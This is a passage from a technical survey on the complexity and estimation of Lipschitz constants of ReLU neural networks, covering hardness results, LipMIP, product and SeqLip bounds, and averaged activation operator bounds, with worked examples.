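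For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this is a fast algorithm in the sense of the last section, but the exponent soon makes it useless. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the estimate rises from a million regions for two inputs to 10³⁰ for ten. An algorithm that took 2^d × n² steps would need only about a billion steps for ten inputs, and each further input would double the time. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size. The function g can grow arbitrarily fast, but d must not appear in the exponent of the size.

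Computing the Lipschitz constant is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in d for 2-layer networks, in the Euclidean, sum and maximum norms. W[1]-hardness is evidence against fixed-parameter tractability, much as NP-hardness is evidence against polynomial-time algorithms. If one W[1]-hard problem were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in the class W[1] would be too, including finding k points in a graph that are all joined to one another, with k as the parameter. Froese and colleagues also show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d. A better algorithm might halve the exponent but could not make it grow more slowly than d, so listing the regions is essentially optimal in this sense.

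### Finding a clique with a slope

The proof has to encode a large graph in a network with few inputs. Froese and colleagues start from the multicolored clique problem instead of Max-Cut, because the Max-Cut network has one input for every edge. In the clique problem, each point of a graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether one can choose a point of each colour so that every two chosen points are joined by an edge. Their network has one input per colour plus one extra, however large the graph is.

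Every point has a whole number as its label, and the value of input x_c selects a point of colour c. To check that this value is a label, the network computes a function of x_c that is zero except for a narrow tent of height 1 over each label of that colour. Three ReLU neurons are enough for each tent. For each pair of colours, the network also computes a function of the sum of the two inputs. This function has a tent for each edge between those colours, placed over the sum of the labels of the edge's two endpoints. The labels come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, so the sum of two labels identifies the edge.

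There are T = k + k(k−1)/2 of these functions, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. They can all be positive at the same input only if the selected points form a clique with one point of each colour.

The extra input y turns this into a question about slopes. Raising y slightly shifts every colour's input by T times as much. The colour tents have slopes of ±8. The edge tents have slopes of ±4, but each depends on the sum of two inputs, which shifts twice as fast, so each tent of either kind can contribute 8T to the slope in the direction of y. If the graph has the desired clique, some input lies on the rising side of T tents at once, and the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². If the graph has no such clique, at every input at least one function is flat, and the constant is at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8.

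For example, suppose there are two red points with labels 1 and 2, two blue points with labels 4 and 8, and one edge from 2 to 4. Then T = 3, and there is an edge tent at x₁ + x₂ = 6. The input (2, 4) is at the top of both colour tents and the edge tent, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 72. Without the edge, it would be at most 64.

For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues replace the edge tests with logical formulas, and each additional hidden layer evaluates another level of "and" or "or". The problem for m-layer networks is then hard for W[m−1], a class that most complexity theorists believe grows strictly larger with m.

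Several other groups independently reached related results in 2026. As Froese and colleagues recount, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved W[1]-hardness for the Euclidean norm, while Das and colleagues and a group led by Cao proved it for a family of norms between the sum norm and the maximum norm. These proofs work for convex 2-layer networks, which the proof with tents above does not cover because the tents need negative output weights. However, only the proof with tents covers the sum and maximum norms.

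This difference matters because convex networks are easier in exactly those two norms. For the sum norm, the fast method from the last section works at any depth and solves 2d linear programs. Froese and colleagues show that the maximum norm takes 2^d linear programs, one for each combination of plus and minus signs on the gradient's coordinates, which makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable. Ten inputs need 1,024 linear programs, which is practical, but a small image with 784 pixels would need far too many.

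### Approximation with few inputs

The gap between 8T² and 8T² − 8 is a small fraction of the constant when T is large, so the clique proof does not rule out good approximations for networks with few inputs. A simple geometric argument shows that such approximations exist for convex 2-layer networks.

The Lipschitz constant of such a network is the length of the longest vector v in its zonotope, and the gradient at an input u is the corner farthest in the direction of u. If the angle between u and v is θ, that corner has length at least ‖v‖ cos θ. With two inputs, 23 evenly spaced directions always include one within 8 degrees of v, so the longest of the 23 corners has length at least 99 percent of the constant, however many neurons the network has. Dividing that length by 0.99 gives a valid upper bound.

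The number of directions depends on the accuracy and grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but it does not depend on the number of neurons. Froese and colleagues cite a 2018 sampling method by Shenmaier that, for d inputs and a relative error of ε, takes on the order of (1 + 2/ε)^d steps times a polynomial in the size of the network. At an error of 10 percent, the first factor is about 9,000 for three inputs and 17 trillion for ten.

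Froese and colleagues propose another method that first replaces the zonotope's n vectors with roughly d log d / ε² new ones that give nearly the same shape, then checks every corner. Its worst-case running time is longer than that of Shenmaier's method, though they expect it may sometimes be faster in practice. Both methods are randomized and can fail with some probability, so a robustness certificate based on either would carry the same risk. Cao's group has a deterministic method, which would avoid this risk, and also proved that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of 1/ε in the running time must grow in proportion to d.

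The geometric argument fails when some output weights are negative. The function may then be steepest in a narrow region that all the chosen directions miss, with much gentler slopes on either side. For 3-layer networks, approximation stays hard even with few inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that the zero test remains W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, and therefore so does approximation within any factor.

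### One input and many layers

The linear regions of a network with a single input are intervals, and their number can grow exponentially with depth. The function g(x) = σ(2x) − 2σ(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying g to its own output gives two such peaks, and applying it again gives four. In general, v applications give a sawtooth with 2^v linear pieces, so thirty layers of two neurons each can produce a billion pieces.

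Li and colleagues use this sawtooth to encode MAX-2SAT, the problem of setting v true-or-false variables to satisfy as many clauses, such as "A or not B", as possible. Each of 2^v small intervals represents one setting of the variables. For each variable, the network computes a signal that forms a steep tent on every interval where the variable is true and is zero elsewhere. ReLU neurons can compute "or" by taking the larger of two signals, so on each interval a clause yields the same steep tent if the setting satisfies it and zero if not. Summing the clauses multiplies the tent by the number of satisfied clauses. A single clause's tent has slopes ±2^(v+1), so the Lipschitz constant is 2^(v+1) times the largest number of clauses that one setting can satisfy.

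By a theorem of Håstad, approximating MAX-2SAT within a factor below 22/21 is NP-hard, and therefore so is approximating the Lipschitz constant of deep networks with one input within such a factor. Froese and colleagues strengthen this to every factor. They encode choices that would otherwise need separate inputs as the digits of a single number, and each early layer of their network reads one digit. The same construction shows that the exponent in the running time of any exact algorithm must grow in proportion to the number of layers, even with one input. Limiting only the number of inputs or only the number of layers therefore does not make the general problem easy.

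### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

Exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. One of them is LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm for computing the exact local Lipschitz constant over a bounded region, such as a box around an image. It writes the calculation as a mixed-integer program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Standard software can then solve the program.

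LipMIP first pushes the input region through the network to find limits l and u for the input z of each ReLU. If both limits are positive or both are negative, the neuron is on or off throughout the region, and no choice remains. Otherwise, the program has a switch a, equal to 0 or 1, and the constraint

l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

With a = 1 this forces z to be at least 0, and with a = 0 it forces z to be at most 0. (The inequalities in the paper's appendix differ slightly and, as printed, would exclude some valid inputs.)

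The backward pass, which computes the gradient from the output to the input, multiplies a number t by the same switch at every neuron. A product of two variables is not linear, but because a is 0 or 1, linear constraints can still express y = a·t. If t lies between l and u, these are

l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and t − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ t − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, the second pair forces y = t, and when a = 0, the first pair forces y = 0. The same constraints give the output of each ReLU in the forward pass. Because the two passes share the switches, the forward pass excludes activation patterns that no input in the region produces. Additional switches express the absolute values and maxima needed for the norm of the gradient.

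Network C is an exception. For inputs between −1 and 1, the program maximizes a₁ + a₂. Away from x = 0, the constraints allow only one switch to be 1. But both neurons switch at x = 0, so both switches may be 1 there, and the program returns 2 instead of the true constant 1. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such networks with the same condition that rules out wrong slopes in automatic differentiation. Changing the second neuron's bias from 0 to −0.01 makes the program return 1.

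The table gives LipMIP's average run times on a desktop computer, using at most two processor threads. One set of networks was trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, another was trained to classify artificial data, and the third had random weights.

| Networks | Inputs | Hidden layers | Region | Norm of the input change | Average time (standard deviation) |
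|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ones and sevens | 784 | 3 layers of 20 | radius 0.1 around a point | maximum | 69 s (70 s) |
| MNIST ones and sevens | 784 | 3 layers of 20 | radius 0.1 around a point | sum | 4.6 s (2.5 s) |
| Artificial data | 10 | 3 layers of 20 to 30 | unit cube | maximum | 39 s (35 s) |
| Random weights | 16 | 2 layers of 16 | unit cube | sum | 19 s (19 s) |

The MNIST networks have 60 hidden neurons and so up to 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) activation patterns. Trying them all would take far longer than the minute the method needs. Small regions take less time because they leave fewer neurons undecided. The large standard deviations mean that networks of the same size can take very different amounts of time. None of the networks in the table has more than 80 hidden neurons, and Jordan and Dimakis consider the method unlikely to scale to large image classifiers.

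Exact values are still useful on small networks because they show how training changes the constant itself rather than just a bound on it. In one experiment, Jordan and Dimakis trained networks with two inputs and 80 hidden neurons and ran LipMIP every 25 passes through the data. The constant rose during training. Penalizing the squares of the weights to keep them small surprisingly made the constant larger than using no penalty did. Training on adversarial examples kept it lower than any other method they tried.

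LipMIP handles the sum and maximum norms because linear constraints can express them. Linear constraints cannot express the Euclidean length of a gradient, so Euclidean certificates require converting the result, which Li and colleagues criticize as conservative. The exact constant for the maximum norm is always a valid Euclidean bound, but with d inputs it can be up to √d times the exact Euclidean constant, or 28 times for 784 inputs.

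The solver can also stop early. As it runs, it tracks the best value found so far and an upper limit on the true value, and this upper limit is always a valid Lipschitz bound. In one test on networks trained on artificial data, the exact answer took 60 seconds on average. Stopping when the two values were within 10 percent of each other still took 51 seconds and gave a bound about 9 percent too high. Stopping at a gap of 100 percent took 15 seconds and gave a bound 70 percent too high.

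Letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, which took 0.03 seconds in the same test but gave a bound almost five times the true constant. Fractional switches let neurons that can never be on together be almost fully on at the same time. In network C with the shifted bias, for example, the linear program returns 1.99, although the true constant is 1.

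## Why multiplying the layer norms overestimates

Exact methods can handle networks with a few dozen neurons, but an image classifier may have millions of weights. For networks that large, people usually bound the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the norms of the layers. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call this arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks. It is quick to compute but often far too large, because it allows for combinations of neurons that can never be on together and assumes that every layer stretches the same direction most.

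### The product bound and its cost

Each matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its norm, and neither the biases nor ReLU can lengthen it. Applying this to every layer gives the product bound:

L(f) ≤ ‖Wₘ‖ × ‖Wₘ₋₁‖ × … × ‖W₁‖.

Multiplying the layer norms requires computing only one spectral norm per layer, usually by power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, replaces it with WᵀWv, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each step enlarges the part of v along the direction W stretches most more than any other part, so v turns towards that direction and ‖Wv‖ approaches ‖W‖. For the matrix diag(4, 1) in network A, if v starts with two equal coordinates, ‖Wv‖ is 2.92 at first, 3.993 after one step and 3.99997 after two. Convergence is slower if the two largest singular values are close together. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a strict certificate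 needs a small safety margin.

Each step of power iteration takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the layer. For a convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, the matrix W may be too large to write down. Scaman and Virmaux avoid forming it by using the function g(v) = ½‖T(v) − T(0)‖², where T is the layer without its activation. The gradient of g is WᵀWv, so automatic differentiation can carry out a step without the matrix.

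The AutoLip algorithm extends the product bound to networks that are not simple chains of layers. It goes through the network's operations in order. For each operation, it multiplies each input's Lipschitz bound by the operation's largest slope with respect to that input, then adds the products to get a bound for the result. For a layer that computes x + h(x), this gives 1 plus the bound for h. For a chain of matrices and ReLUs, it gives the product bound.

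The product of the weight norms is a valid bound only if no operation between the matrices increases the distance between two vectors. Layers that rescale a vector to a fixed length can increase it, because two short vectors that are close together may end up far apart. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs networks with normalization layers whose Lipschitz constants grow exponentially with depth, even though every weight matrix has norm 1. Vision transformers have no product bound, as Khromov and Singh note in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another.

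### The formal global Lipschitz constant

Between the true constant and the product bound lies a third number, which shows where the product bound loses accuracy. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call it the formal global Lipschitz constant. For a ReLU network it is

F(f) = the maximum of ‖Wₘ Dₘ₋₁ Wₘ₋₁ … D₁ W₁‖ over all diagonal matrices D with entries 0 or 1.

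This is the largest Jacobian norm if we allow every activation pattern, including those that no input produces. Letting the entries take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same maximum, by the same convexity argument as in the hardness proof. The three numbers always come in the same order:

L(f) ≤ F(f) ≤ ‖Wₘ‖ × … × ‖W₁‖.

L(f) is at most F(f), because L(f) is the largest norm among the patterns that occur and F(f) is the largest among all patterns. F(f) is at most the product bound, because the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and no D has a norm above 1.

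| Network | True constant | Formal constant | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.66 | 5.66 | 4 × √17 ≈ 16.49 |
| B | 1 | 1 | √2 × √2 = 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | √2 × √2 = 2 |

In network C, the two neurons are never on together, but the formal constant still includes that pattern, which has slope 2. Impossible patterns don't raise the formal constant in networks A and B, because all four patterns occur in A and the impossible pattern in B has slope 0. The true and formal constants are equal for every 2-layer network with one output, no biases and positive output weights, because some input always produces the pattern whose vectors have the longest sum.

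The formula for F(f) doesn't include the biases, although they help determine which activation patterns occur. F(f) is the largest true constant that a network with the given weight matrices can have for any choice of biases. For any activation pattern, we can set the input to 0 and choose the biases layer by layer so that the input to each ReLU is 1 if the neuron should be on and −1 if it should be off. The chosen pattern then occurs at 0 and at all nearby inputs. A method must therefore use the biases to prove a bound below F(f). In network C, for example, biases of 1 raise the true constant to the formal constant of 2.

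The formal constant is also NP-hard to compute, because it equals the true constant in the networks that Scaman and Virmaux used for their hardness proof, where every activation pattern occurs.

### When the most-stretched directions don't line up

The product bound equals the formal constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. These directions come from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. W maps each column of V to the matching column of U, scaled by the matching singular value.

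For a 2-layer network, let u be the output direction that belongs to the largest singular value of W₁, and let v be the input direction that W₂ stretches most. ReLU sits between them and can only keep or delete coordinates. The alignment of the two layers is

a = the maximum of |v₁s₁u₁ + … + vₙsₙuₙ| over all switches s₁, …, sₙ equal to 0 or 1.

The alignment is at most 1. In network A, u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 4)/√17, so the alignment is only 1/√17 ≈ 0.24, because the first matrix stretches the first coordinate most and the second matrix mainly stretches the second. In network B, u = (1, −1)/√2 and v = (1, 1)/√2 are perpendicular, and the largest alignment possible with ReLU is ½, reached by deleting one coordinate. In network C, both vectors are (1, −1)/√2, so the alignment is 1 and the product bound equals the formal constant.

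For networks B and C, the formal constant equals the product bound times the alignment, because each matrix has only one nonzero singular value. For network A, this calculation would give 4, which is too low because it omits the second coordinate. W₁ leaves that coordinate unchanged and W₂ multiplies it by 4, so both coordinates contribute equally to the Jacobian [4 4].

The product bound would be exact for network A if a rotation that turns u onto v replaced the ReLU. The bound has to cover this case because it holds for any activation that never increases distances, and rotations never do. Syed and Hu attribute the looseness to this generality, since the bound does not use the fact that the slopes of ReLU lie between 0 and 1. The next section introduces averaged operators, which do use this fact.

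### SeqLip and the factor of π

SeqLip, the second algorithm of Scaman and Virmaux, reduces the loss from misaligned directions by treating two neighbouring matrices at a time. It replaces each matrix with its singular value decomposition and splits the singular values of every inner matrix evenly between its two neighbours by taking square roots. For a 3-layer network, the bound is

max over D₂ of ‖Σ₃ V₃ᵀ D₂ U₂ Σ₂^½‖ × max over D₁ of ‖Σ₂^½ V₂ᵀ D₁ U₁ Σ₁‖.

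Each factor contains only one layer of switches, so the algorithm can maximize each factor separately. In a 10-layer network with 20 neurons in each hidden layer, trying every pattern one layer at a time takes 9 × 2²⁰, or about 9 million, norm calculations, compared with 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, for every pattern of the whole network.

The SeqLip bound lies between the formal constant and the product bound. With two layers there is nothing to split, so SeqLip equals the formal constant, which is 5.66 for network A, 1 for B and 2 for C. In deeper networks, it can be larger than the formal constant because each factor may reach its maximum for a different direction. SeqLip doesn't use the biases, so it can't remove the overestimate caused by activation patterns that no input can produce.

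Scaman and Virmaux calculate how much SeqLip can gain when the layers are unrelated. Let u and v be independent random directions in n dimensions. The sum in the alignment is largest when the active neurons are exactly those with positive vₖuₖ. Each coordinate of a random direction behaves like a standard normal variable divided by √n, and the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π). The average of |vₖuₖ| is therefore about 2/(πn), and the n terms add up to about 2/π. About half of this comes from positive terms, so the alignment approaches 1/π ≈ 0.32 as n grows. Without ReLU, the alignment would be close to zero, because two random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. A well-chosen activation pattern raises it considerably, but about two thirds of the stretch is still lost.

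If the largest singular value of each matrix is much larger than the others, every activation layer therefore reduces the bound by a factor of π. A network with m matrices has m−1 activation layers, so SeqLip improves on the product bound by π^(m−1), which is about 97 for five layers. Scaman and Virmaux call this the best improvement one can hope for. That holds for random directions, but particular matrices can be less well aligned, as in network A, where the value is 0.24.

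The gain shrinks when the other singular values are not negligible. Let r and r′ be the ratios of the second-largest to the largest singular value in the matrices before and after an activation layer. Scaman and Virmaux prove that this layer multiplies the product bound by at most

√((1 − r − r′)a² + r + r′ + rr′).

For network A, r = ¼, r′ = 0 and a² = 1/17. The factor is 0.54, which gives a bound of 8.94, while SeqLip finds 5.66. If r and r′ add up to 1 or more, the factor is at least 1 and the theorem guarantees no improvement. In a test with artificial matrices, whose largest singular value was 1 and other singular values all equalled a chosen r, SeqLip came close to the ideal π^(m−1) only for small r.

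### How loose the bounds are in trained networks

In 2018, Scaman and Virmaux measured how loose the bound is on the same small two-input networks on which they tested simulated annealing. They had trained these networks to reproduce a random smooth function from 15,000 of its points.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
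| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

As depth increased from 4 to 10 layers, the constant found by grid search less than tripled, while the product bound grew almost 600-fold. SeqLip reduced the bound for the 10-layer network by a factor of 7.8, compared with a factor of about 30,000 in the ideal case. The reduced bound was still 144 times too large.

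For layers too wide for a full search, Scaman and Virmaux use greedy SeqLip, which applies the gradient ascent on switches described earlier, so its result is a heuristic estimate rather than a proved bound. In the 10-layer network, it returned 2,463.36, while the full search gave 2,463.44.

For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product bound is 3.62×10⁷ and greedy SeqLip gives 5.45×10⁶. To make the calculation feasible, Scaman and Virmaux kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. Dropping the others can only lower the result, and the greedy search may miss the maximum, so 5.45×10⁶ may not be a valid upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux did not determine how far either figure is from the true constant.

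Experiments by Wang and colleagues let us separate the two kinds of loss. They trained networks on MNIST, measuring input changes in the maximum norm and output changes in a single class score. Besides the product bound, they computed an upper bound on the formal constant with a semidefinite program, which a later section explains. They also recorded the largest gradient norm across 200,000 random inputs, which can't exceed the true constant.

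| Network | Product bound | Upper bound on the formal constant | Largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden neurons | 579 | 185 | 175 |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden neurons | 2,697 | 425 | 307 |
| 8 layers, 64 neurons per hidden layer | 82,370,000 | 8,327 | 1,131 |

For the smallest network, they also tried every activation pattern and found a formal constant of 175.24, the same as the largest sampled gradient. Impossible patterns therefore do not loosen the bound in this network, and misaligned directions account for the whole factor of 3.3. In the 8-layer network, the formal constant is at most 8,327, so misalignment makes the product bound at least 9,800 times too large. Impossible patterns can add at most another factor of 7.4. These results cover only three networks and one norm, but they suggest that most of the overestimate in deep networks comes from misaligned directions.

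### Depth, width and training

Random networks show why the looseness grows so quickly with depth. In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) study networks without biases, using the random weights common at the start of training. They prove that if the hidden layers are wide enough, the true Euclidean constant is, with high probability, within a fixed factor of √(d · ln(eh)), where d is the number of inputs and h the number of hidden layers. Going from 1 hidden layer to 50 increases this expression by a factor of only 2.2.

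The product bound for the same networks grows exponentially with depth. Multiplying by one of these square random matrices makes a typical vector √2 times longer, and ReLU then turns off about half the neurons and shortens it by the same factor, so its length stays the same on average. The spectral norm measures the stretch in the most-stretched direction, which is about 2√2 ≈ 2.8 for a large square matrix of this kind. Each additional hidden layer therefore multiplies the product bound by 2.8 but hardly changes the true constant. After 50 layers, the bound has grown by a factor of around 10²².

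Khromov and Singh found gaps of this size in ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. Its product bound was about 10²⁷ before training. During training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gap between the bound and the largest gradient norm they observed reached about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes the bound too loose to use in any certificate.

The largest observed gradient norm is only a lower bound on the true constant, so the product bound may overestimate the constant by less than this gap. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is close, at least for inputs that resemble the data. In a small classifier with two inputs, the largest gradient norm at the training points was 136, and a search over a million points covering the whole input region found 144, while the product bound was 389. In ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, mixing the images with the largest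 gradients raised the norms by less than a factor of two. Neither test rules out a much steeper region far from the data in a large network, which would raise the global constant.

For shallow networks, the product can be quite accurate. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* tested a similar layer-by-layer bound in 2026 on 2-layer networks that process graphs. The bound was 1.0 to 2.0 times the norm of the network's Jacobian on one standard dataset and 1.3 to 4.0 times on another. These ratios use the Jacobian at the given data, so the bound may be even closer to the global constant.

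Width has a less regular effect. In the random networks, the last matrix has a norm of about √n for n neurons per layer, so the product bound grows with width while the true constant does not. But when Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width, both the product bound and the observed gradients rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, report the same peak in their upper bound for two types of image classifier.

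Training generally increases the product bound, but the true constant may grow as well. Khromov and Singh describe the bound and the observed gradients as diverging during training, which is true of their difference but not always of their ratio. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 neurons, the gradients grew 63-fold and the bound 66-fold, so the ratio hardly changed. With 65,536 neurons per layer, the gradients grew 40-fold and the bound only 10-fold, so the bound became tighter relative to the gradients.

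In deep networks, moderate growth in each layer's norm greatly increases the product. If training makes each of 50 norms 1.5 times larger, the product grows by a factor of more than 600 million. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) analyses how the upper bound changes during training and includes a result on its unbounded growth near convergence.

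## Averaged activation operators and the bound they give

The product bound must hold even for activations that rotate one layer's most-stretched direction onto the next layer's. ReLU can't rotate inputs this way, because half of it is the identity. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) splits each activation into an identity part and a remainder. In the identity part, neighbouring weight matrices are multiplied directly, so any misalignment between them lowers the bound.

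### ReLU is half identity and half absolute value

A map Q is nonexpansive if it never increases the distance between two points:

‖Q(x) − Q(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Rotations and reflections are nonexpansive, and so is taking the absolute value of every coordinate. A map R is averaged, with averaging constant α between 0 and 1, if

R(x) = (1 − α)x + αQ(x) for some nonexpansive map Q.

R is the identity if α = 0 and can be any nonexpansive map if α = 1. If α = ½, R is called firmly nonexpansive. A map that satisfies the definition for one α also satisfies it for every larger α, so the averaging constant of an activation means the smallest α that satisfies it.

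For ReLU, the split is

σ(t) = ½t + ½|t|.

ReLU can be written as ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, since the two terms add up to t when t is positive and cancel when t is negative. The absolute value is nonexpansive, so ReLU is averaged with α = ½. No smaller α works, because the slopes of an α-averaged function are at least 1 − 2α, and ReLU has slope 0 for negative t.

For any activation that acts on one number at a time, solving the definition for Q gives Q(t) = t + (R(t) − t)/α. Where R has slope s, Q has slope 1 − (1 − s)/α. This must lie between −1 and 1. It is at most 1 whenever s is at most 1, and it is at least −1 whenever α is at least (1 − s)/2. The lowest slope is the most demanding, so

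α = (1 − the lowest slope of R) / 2.

| Activation | Range of slopes | α |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU (t if positive, 0.01t if negative) | 0.01 to 1 | 0.495 |
| ReLU | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| tanh | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Scaled swish, 10t / (11(1 + e⁻ᵗ)) | −0.091 to 1 | 0.546 |
| Gaussian, exp(−t²) | −0.858 to 0.858 | 0.929 |
| Sine | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Every increasing activation with slopes of at most 1 has α ≤ ½. Activations that decrease somewhere have α > ½, and if the slope reaches −1, the identity part has weight zero. The formula gives α = 0.5454 for scaled swish. Combettes and Pesquet's value of 0.546 is slightly larger, so it is still valid.

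Scaled swish needs the factor 10/11 because the usual swish, t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), has slopes of up to 1.1 and so is not nonexpansive. A network that uses the usual swish still fits the theory if we multiply the next weight matrix by 1.1 to make up for the scaling.

Some activations, such as sorting the coordinates of a vector, act on several neurons at once. Sorting has α = 1, since swapping two coordinates is a reflection. If a layer mixes different activations, its averaging constant is the largest of their constants.

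### The bound for two and three layers

Take a 2-layer network and two inputs x and y. After the first matrix, the two inputs differ by d = W₁(x − y), because the biases cancel. After the activation, they differ by

(1 − α)d + αe,

where e is the difference between the two values of Q. Since Q is nonexpansive, e is no longer than d, but we know nothing about its direction. The second matrix turns the difference into (1 − α)W₂d + αW₂e.

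In the first term, W₂d = W₂W₁(x − y), whose length is at most ‖W₂W₁‖ ‖x − y‖. In the second, ‖W₂e‖ is at most ‖W₂‖ ‖d‖, which is at most ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖x − y‖. Adding the two gives

L(f) ≤ (1 − α)‖W₂W₁‖ + α‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖,

and for ReLU

L(f) ≤ ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖).

For two layers, the averaged bound is the mean of the product bound and the Lipschitz constant the network would have without its activation.

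For network A, W₂W₁ = [4 4] has norm 5.66 and the product bound is 16.49, so the averaged bound is 11.07. For network B, W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0 and the product bound is 2, so the averaged bound is 1, which is exact. For network C, W₂W₁ = 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the product bound, so the averaged bound is also 2.

The value for network A is almost twice the true constant because the bound uses only α and ignores that ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The activation ½x + ½Q(x), where Q is the rotation that turns (1, 0) onto (1, 4)/√17, the direction W₂ stretches most, also has α = ½. It would give network A a Lipschitz constant of 10.4, so any bound that uses only the weight matrices and α = ½ must be at least 10.4 for these matrices.

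With three layers, there are two activations to split, and each can contribute its identity part or its remainder. For ReLU, this gives four equally weighted terms:

L(f) ≤ ¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖).

When an activation contributes its identity part, we multiply the matrices on either side of it before taking a norm. If it contributes its remainder instead, we take the norms on each side separately and multiply them.

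For activations that act on each neuron separately, the same argument works in the maximum norm or the sum norm, as long as every layer uses the same norm. In the maximum norm, network A has a product bound of 20 and an averaged bound of 14, while its true constant is 8.

### Any number of layers

In an m-layer network, there are m−1 activations and so 2^(m−1) ways to choose where the product breaks. Let J be the set of activations at which it breaks, and let αⱼ be the averaging constant of activation j. The averaged bound is

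θₘ = the sum over all J of (the product of αⱼ for j in J) × (the product of 1 − αⱼ for j not in J) × (the product of the norms of the merged matrices).

Combettes and Pesquet prove this by induction. They split the last activation, which leaves two networks with one activation fewer. In one network, Wₘ and Wₘ₋₁ merge into a single matrix, while in the other, Wₘ remains separate and contributes a factor ‖Wₘ‖. The bound for m−1 layers then applies to each.

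The weights in the sum are probabilities. Imagine tossing a coin for every activation, with probability αⱼ of breaking the product at activation j. The averaged bound is the expected product of norms. No outcome gives less than ‖Wₘ…W₁‖ or more than the full product of layer norms, so

‖Wₘ…W₁‖ ≤ θₘ ≤ ‖Wₘ‖ × … × ‖W₁‖.

Adding up the terms one by one is impossible for deep networks, since 50 layers give about 6 × 10¹⁴ of them. Grouping the terms by the position of the last break avoids this. If the last break comes after matrix i, everything after it merges into the single matrix Wₘ…Wᵢ₊₁, and the terms for everything before it add up to θᵢ, the averaged bound for the first i layers. For ReLU, this gives the recursion

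θₘ = ½‖Wₘ‖θₘ₋₁ + ¼‖WₘWₘ₋₁‖θₘ₋₂ + … + (1/2^(m−1))‖Wₘ…W₂‖θ₁ + (1/2^(m−1))‖Wₘ…W₁‖,

which starts from θ₁ = ‖W₁‖. The last term covers the case without any break. The recursion needs one norm for every run of consecutive matrices, m(m+1)/2 in total, or 1,275 for 50 layers.

For example, take the 3-layer network that computes σ(−|x|), with W₁ = [1; −1], W₂ = [−1 −1] and W₃ = 1. The recursion starts with θ₁ = √2. Since W₂W₁ = 0, the next value is θ₂ = ½ × √2 × √2 = 1. The last step is

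θ₃ = ½ × 1 × 1 + ¼ × √2 × √2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.

For comparison, the product bound is 2 and the true constant is 0.

### The gain is at most a factor of 2 per activation

One term of the sum is the full product of layer norms. For ReLU, this term has weight 1/2^(m−1) and the other terms are never negative, so the averaged bound is at least the product bound divided by 2^(m−1). Network B attains this minimum, as its bound falls from 2 to 1. With other activations, averaging can reduce the product bound by a factor of at most the product of the 1/αⱼ. For sine and absolute value, each 1/αⱼ is 1, so the bound doesn't improve.

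Because of this limit, much of the overestimate remains in deep networks. In the 10-layer network that Scaman and Virmaux trained, the product bound was 1,126 times the largest Jacobian norm found by grid search. The averaged bound can reduce it by a factor of at most 512, so it would still be at least 2.2 times that norm. In the 8-layer network of Wang and colleagues, the product bound was at least 9,800 times the formal global Lipschitz constant, and the averaged bound can reduce it by a factor of at most 128.

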